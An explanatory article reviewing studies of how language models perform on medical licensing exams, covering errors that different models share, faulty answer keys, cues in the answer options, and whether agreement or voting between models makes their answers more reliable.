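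The question that met the criteria both times described two lesions, one in the lung and one elsewhere. A biopsy had shown that the lung lesion was cancer from the digestive tract. Without the report, 32 of the 34 models chose a chest wall metastasis of rectal cancer, and only one chose the listed answer, encapsulated fat necrosis. Farajiamiri and colleagues say that the models assumed the question was about the biopsied lesion. If so, the models misinterpreted the question and did not share a false medical fact.

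Another question described a patient with bone cancer whose blood pressure fell immediately after major orthopaedic surgery. A scan showed blockages in the arteries of both lungs. With the report, 28 models chose an ordinary blood clot, the more common cause after surgery, but the listed answer was a blockage by tumour tissue. According to Farajiamiri and colleagues, nothing in the description could distinguish the two. The researchers who wrote the question left out the images to make a text-only test. The models' choice may have been reasonable given the information they had.

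Such extreme cases were rare. When the models worked unaided, the most popular answer was wrong on 12 of the 104 questions in the larger of the study's two question sets. On those 12 questions, typically 58% of the models chose that answer, compared with 85% when the most popular answer was right. Models from different companies often chose the same wrong answer, but many chose a different answer.

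#### Errors in the test itself

Faulty questions can account for a large share of a strong model's errors. Liu, Liu and Wright (2026), in *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, examined the 63 of MedQA's 1,273 licensing questions that OpenAI's o1 missed. They traced each question to the website it came from. Fourteen lacked a figure needed for the answer, and twelve contained ambiguities that the websites had since corrected, so 26 of the 63 apparent errors (41%) involved a faulty question.

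One question asked for the most likely cause of a heart murmur in a three-month-old infant. The website later added that the infant had tetany, a kind of muscle spasm. That detail points to the answer in the key, a genetic deletion, rather than to the mother's drinking during pregnancy, but MedQA still had the old text. Neither o1 nor o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, pointed out a problem with any of the 26 faulty questions, and the later GPT-5.2 did so for only six.

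Liu and colleagues checked only questions that o1 had missed, so their audit can't show how many faulty questions o1 answered correctly. The 41% figure also can't be applied to the LEK, which has a different source and a formal procedure for objections. But the audit does show that researchers need to check the questions before attributing a shared failure to a gap in knowledge.

The models' errors still overlapped on the remaining 37 questions, where three other models each missed between 19 and 23 (51% to 62%). Each answered the rest correctly, so their knowledge was not the same as o1's. Even when several models missed the same question, their written reasoning could go wrong at different points. One question required them to connect a missing antibody, IgA, with coeliac disease and then with vitamin E deficiency. In its reasoning, o1 recognised both deficiencies but did not connect them.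 GPT-4.5 associated the correct option with hereditary disorders and rejected it, while o3-mini chose the only option that mentioned antibodies. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these examples suggest that a shared failure can have more than one cause.

*Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (2026) used identical errors to look for faults in an answer key. The study tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, five times each on the exam's 99 valid questions. It flagged a question if at least three models chose the same wrong option in every run. The study reshuffled the options for each run, so a preference for one position can't explain these errors, though it might explain shared errors on the LEK.

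The team flagged nine questions. On one of them, question 77, all ten models chose the same option, and the institute that runs the exam later changed the answer from D to B. The most accurate system, a Brazilian medical model called Charcot, averaged three errors per run, including question 77, so the mistake in the key accounted for a third of its apparent errors. The other eight questions show that models released in 2025 still consistently made identical errors, although the criterion required only three of the ten models to agree.

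In some newer results on medical genetics questions, however, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 missed partly different items. Each made only five to nine errors, too few to measure the overlap well. If one model made five errors and another shared three of them, the true overlap could plausibly be anywhere between 15% and 95%.

### Shared success may come from cues

Shared success is also hard to interpret, because models can find a correct answer without knowing the medicine. Griot and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, tested this with questions about an organ that doesn't exist, the Glianorex. They used language models to write textbooks about it, then multiple-choice questions based on those textbooks. No model could have learned the facts from real medical texts, yet the models tested averaged 64%, while physicians averaged 27%, close to chance.

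The models must have found clues in the questions and options, such as the way a correct answer is phrased. Because language models also wrote the questions, these clues may have been stronger or more familiar to the models than those in a human-written exam. The 64% therefore doesn't estimate how much of a LEK score comes from such clues. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), models' accuracy also fell significantly when researchers changed the format of real exam questions, so part of their success depended on the format.

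Cues like these can raise a question-level correlation even if the models' medical knowledge has little in common. Models that use the same cue will all choose the option it points to, whether that option is right or wrong.

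## How far can exam scores, and agreement between models, be relied on?

Newer models make so few mistakes on licensing exams that there are few left to compare. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, tested four models released in 2025 on 793 questions from the Japanese national exams of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2%, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%, with no statistically significant differences between them. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these scores, because the health ministry released the 2025 exam after all four models' training data cutoffs, and the models did about as well on it as on the 2019 exam.

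In the Japanese results, the models also did worse on questions that students found harder. They scored 97.5% to 98.4% on questions that at least 90% of students got right, and 87.2% to 93.2% on those that fewer than 70% got right. Claude Opus 4.1 missed 8 of the 437 easy questions and 17 of the 133 hard ones, so its error rate was seven times as high on the hard ones. This is compatible with the very low rank correlation that Li and colleagues found on American questions, most of which nearly all the models solved.

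Scores on the Spanish exam for entry to specialist training, the MIR, are higher still. In *Frontier Large Language Models on the 2026 Spanish MIR Examination*, Carpio Salmerón, Carazo-Casas and colleagues (2026) tested models two days after the government published the questions. GPT-5.2 got 199 of 200 right at its highest effort setting. Teachers at AMIR, an academy that prepares candidates for the exam, got 194, and the average candidate got 131. The 199 was the best result from several models and settings, and GPT-5.2 got 197 at the same effort setting when the prompt also told it to act as an expert.

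### What a near-perfect score leaves out

A model that gets one question wrong out of 200 could still have a true error rate of almost 3% on similar questions. It can also share at most one error with another model, so exams of this difficulty can no longer show whether the best models have the same weaknesses.

A high score can also come from a skill other than the one the exam is meant to test. Twenty-four of the MIR questions came with an image, such as a scan or a clinical photograph, and several models got all 24 right. But the AMIR teachers also got all 24 right without seeing the images. Someone who knew the exam well could answer from the text and options alone, so a perfect score on these questions is weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

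Exam questions also leave out much of a doctor's work. They supply the history and the relevant test results, and narrow the possibilities to four or five. The candidate doesn't have to notice that a fact is missing or ask for it, and gets no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### What happens when the questions change

For *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, published in June 2026, a team in Poland tested how much models depend on the exam format. They collected 38,431 questions from the LEK and other professional exams and altered about two-thirds of them, each in one of four ways:

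- Some questions list numbered statements and offer combinations of them as options. The team removed the combinations, and the model had to name exactly the true statements.
- Where an option said that two others were both correct, the team deleted it, and the model had to pick every correct option.
- In other questions, the team replaced the correct answer with "None of the answers is correct".
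- Where a question made sense without its options, the team removed them all and asked for an answer in the model's own words.

The best of the 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered versions, averaged over the three formats that kept a list of answers. It averaged 63.1% on the open-ended questions, which the team scored separately.

Some of the altered tasks are harder in themselves, so Qwen's 30-point fall may not be due entirely to the loss of cues in the options. Suppose a question lists five statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all five right only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). In the original format, the model could often find the answer after judging two or three statements, because these would rule out the other combinations. A person would probably lose points on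 the altered questions too, but the study has no human results on them.

The "none of the answers" format has a different weakness. The correct option is always the same, so a model that tends to choose it scores well even without medical knowledge. MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, was the only model to score higher on the altered Polish-language exams than on the originals, and the researchers traced the gain to its tendency to choose "none of the answers".

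Scores on the unaltered questions also depended on the test's design, so low scores can be as misleading as high ones. Grzybowski and colleagues' earlier prompt included a sample answer, which some models tended to repeat. When the new team removed the sample and restricted replies to valid letters, Meditron3-70B's average score rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, while Qwen3.5-122B's hardly changed.

The team also tested six of the models for contamination, using 200 questions each from 2015, 2020 and 2026. The method, DCQ, tests whether a model can pick out a question's original wording from slightly reworded copies. The contamination estimates ranged from about 3% to 27% and were no lower for 2026 than for the older exams. The researchers took the lack of a drop as a sign that contamination was limited, since a model is less likely to have seen a recent exam.

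This reasoning is weaker for the LEK, because most questions in a new sitting come from the public question bank. Also, the DCQ method tests whether a model recognises a question, not whether it has learned the answer. Comparing contamination with the fall in scores gives better evidence. MedGemma-27B had some of the lowest contamination estimates, at most 15.5%, but lost 44 points on the altered Polish exams and 52 on the English ones. Memorised questions probably don't explain most of that loss.

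The study included no flagship commercial model, such as GPT-5 or Claude. Qwen's 77.3% on the original questions is far below the scores on the Japanese and Spanish exams, and if a stronger model were tested, its score might fall much less. The open-ended scores also depend on marking by another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In a sample of 743 answers, it accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220.

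### What agreement between two models is worth

If one model's exam score is an uncertain guide, a natural safeguard is to ask a second model and trust the answers on which they agree. How well this works depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Let $s$ be the share of shared failures that are identical errors. Then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{s\,P(\text{both wrong})}{P(\text{both right}) + s\,P(\text{both wrong})}.$$

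This example uses GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The numbers of questions that both models got right and both got wrong are the earlier estimates, based on their correlation of 0.58. Their value of $s$ is unknown, so the example uses 60% from the MMLU results on HELM. The comparison column assumes that the models make errors independently and choose wrong options at random.

| | Independent errors, $s$ = 25% | Correlation of 0.58, $s$ = 60% |
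|---|---|---|
| Agree on the right answer | 584 | 659 |
| Agree on a wrong answer | 7 | 62 |
| Disagree | 283 | 153 |
| Error rate when they agree | 1.2% | 8.6% |

Agreement between models still helps identify correct answers. GPT-4o alone is wrong on 15.8% of the questions, but when Claude gives the same answer, that answer is wrong one time in 12, a little over half as often. If the two models' errors were independent, it would be wrong only about one time in 85.

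Disagreement is a useful warning in this example, because GPT-4o is wrong on about half of the 153 questions where it and Claude differ. A doctor who checked only those questions would catch 76 of GPT-4o's 138 errors and miss the 62 where Claude gives the same wrong answer. If the two models' errors were independent, the doctor would catch 131.

The 8.6% depends heavily on the value borrowed from HELM. It would be 3.8% if the two models chose among the wrong options at random when both were wrong, and 13.6% if they always chose the same one. HELM's questions have four options and the LEK's have five, which may make identical errors somewhat less common on the LEK. Some of the agreed answers marked wrong may also be right, if the answer key has errors.

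### Agreement on harder cases

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real patient cases, most of them orthopaedic and nearly all with an image. The systems passed only 21% of the evaluations. On nine of the eleven multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a second opinion from another company's system is rarely an independent check.

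The selection of cases makes the models more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Each case had to contain a feature that the doctors expected to mislead a model, and several of the wrong options were answers the systems had given when asked the question without options. The nine cases show that systems from different companies can make the same mistake, but not how often they do so in ordinary practice.

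Across all 32 cases, the systems' results overlapped modestly more than chance would predict. Two systems received the same verdict, pass or fail, 74.4% of the time, compared with 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. This is a correlation of roughly 0.23, well below the 0.58 for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. All seven systems failed 11 cases, compared with about six expected from their individual pass rates if their failures were independent. Much of the shared failure in *ClinEdge* comes from how hard the cases were.

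Systems that failed the same case also didn't always give the same answer. In one case, a 73-year-old woman had a painful, swollen knee after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. All seven systems failed it. Most diagnosed a fracture near the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone, from the same X-ray. Anyone who compared two conflicting answers would have had a reason to doubt both.

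*Unanimously Wrong* by Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) reports a much higher error rate. On MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, 79.0% of unanimous votes were wrong. However, all eight votes on each question came from one small model, Qwen3-8B, so the result can't show how reliable agreement between different models is. It does show that a model can consistently repeat a wrong answer, which makes repetition a poor test of whether the answer is true.

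The same model's consistent answers were wrong much more often on harder questions. It was unanimous on 746 of the MedQA licensing questions and wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On MedXpertQA, its accuracy was close to chance, so even its most consistent answers were mostly wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tried to distinguish correct unanimous answers from wrong ones. They searched medical texts for evidence against each unanimous answer and then asked the model again. Across three sets of questions, the majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the first answer was wrong, and in 3.3% to 5.5% where it was right. A change is therefore a useful warning that the first answer was wrong, but in each set at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change.

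Larger models can also agree on wrong answers outside medicine. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was slightly more accurate on the same questions, and its answers agreed less often. In a smaller exploratory test, GPT and Claude models also chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

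### Can a vote beat the best model?

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) directly tested voting among different models, using 15 models and 305 multiple-choice law questions. The most popular answer was correct 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often not the most popular one. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

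In the study by Manrique and colleagues, a majority vote of 15 models scored almost 10 points above their average of about 75% and beat 11 of them. It lost only to the four strongest models, whose votes counted no more than those of models that scored below 60%. The conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is therefore too broad. But if the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have reached about 98%, so shared errors removed most of the possible gain. Some of these errors came from the questions, a few of which referred to documents that the models had not received.

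A vote does better if it gives more weight to the models that are likely to be right. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering* (2025), used questions with known answers to learn how far to trust each model. One method adjusted the weight of each model's vote. Another grouped similar questions and chose the most suitable models for each group. The second method beat the best individual model in the combination on all three sets of medical questions:

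| | Best single model in the combination | Choosing models by type of question |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| PubMedQA | 95.3% | 96.4% |
| MedQA | 37.3% | 38.1% |

The six-point gain on MedMCQA came from a low starting point, since guessing would give about 25%. GPT-4 alone scored 71% on a sample of 200 MedMCQA questions. A combination of weak models with different strengths can therefore outperform each of them and still score far below one strong model. The MedQA figures are also hard to interpret, because MedAlpaca, one of the small models, scored 70% on a 200-question sample, nearly twice the combination's score.

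Discussion between models has given similarly mixed results. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined six systems in which copies of a language model play different specialists and discuss a case. These systems sometimes did better than a single model, but often did worse when the single model was already strong. In 5.11% of 14,400 cases, a wrong consensus overrode a correct minority view. An automated auditor counted these failures, and its judgments agreed substantially with medical experts' on a smaller sample.

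### Bean's later work: from exams to use

Bean has since led *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of the construct validity of language-model benchmarks, meaning how well they measure the abilities they are said to measure. The review covers 445 articles from leading conferences. With a team of 29 expert reviewers, Bean and his co-authors found problems in how researchers defined the ability they wanted to test, chose the tasks and scored the answers. They made eight recommendations. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean quotes an academic reviewer who called these, in effect, "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

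The review adds a step that the LEK comparison lacked, which is checking whether an exam measures the ability that matters to a patient. Comparing 16 models on one exam shows which models score higher and where their errors overlap, but checking the exam itself requires evidence from outside it, such as whether higher-scoring models lead to better medical decisions.

The updated text of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues of 1,298 members of the public. Participants worked through ten medical scenarios, either with one of three language models or, in the control group, without one. Those with a model were no better than the control group at choosing an appropriate course of action and were worse at identifying relevant conditions, even though the models did well when tested on the scenarios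 by themselves. People often gave the models incomplete information and had difficulty using their suggestions.

Comparing exam scores could not have revealed this, because an exam gives the model a complete description and scores its answer directly. In the randomised study, a person had to decide what to tell the model and then what to do with the reply. But the scenarios were simulated, so really ill people might have described their symptoms differently.

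Medical training doesn't remove the difficulty. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues with 50 physicians. Access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model performed strongly on its own. In a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, diagnostic accuracy was 14 percentage points lower among physicians who saw erroneous suggestions from a model, even though they had been trained to use AI.
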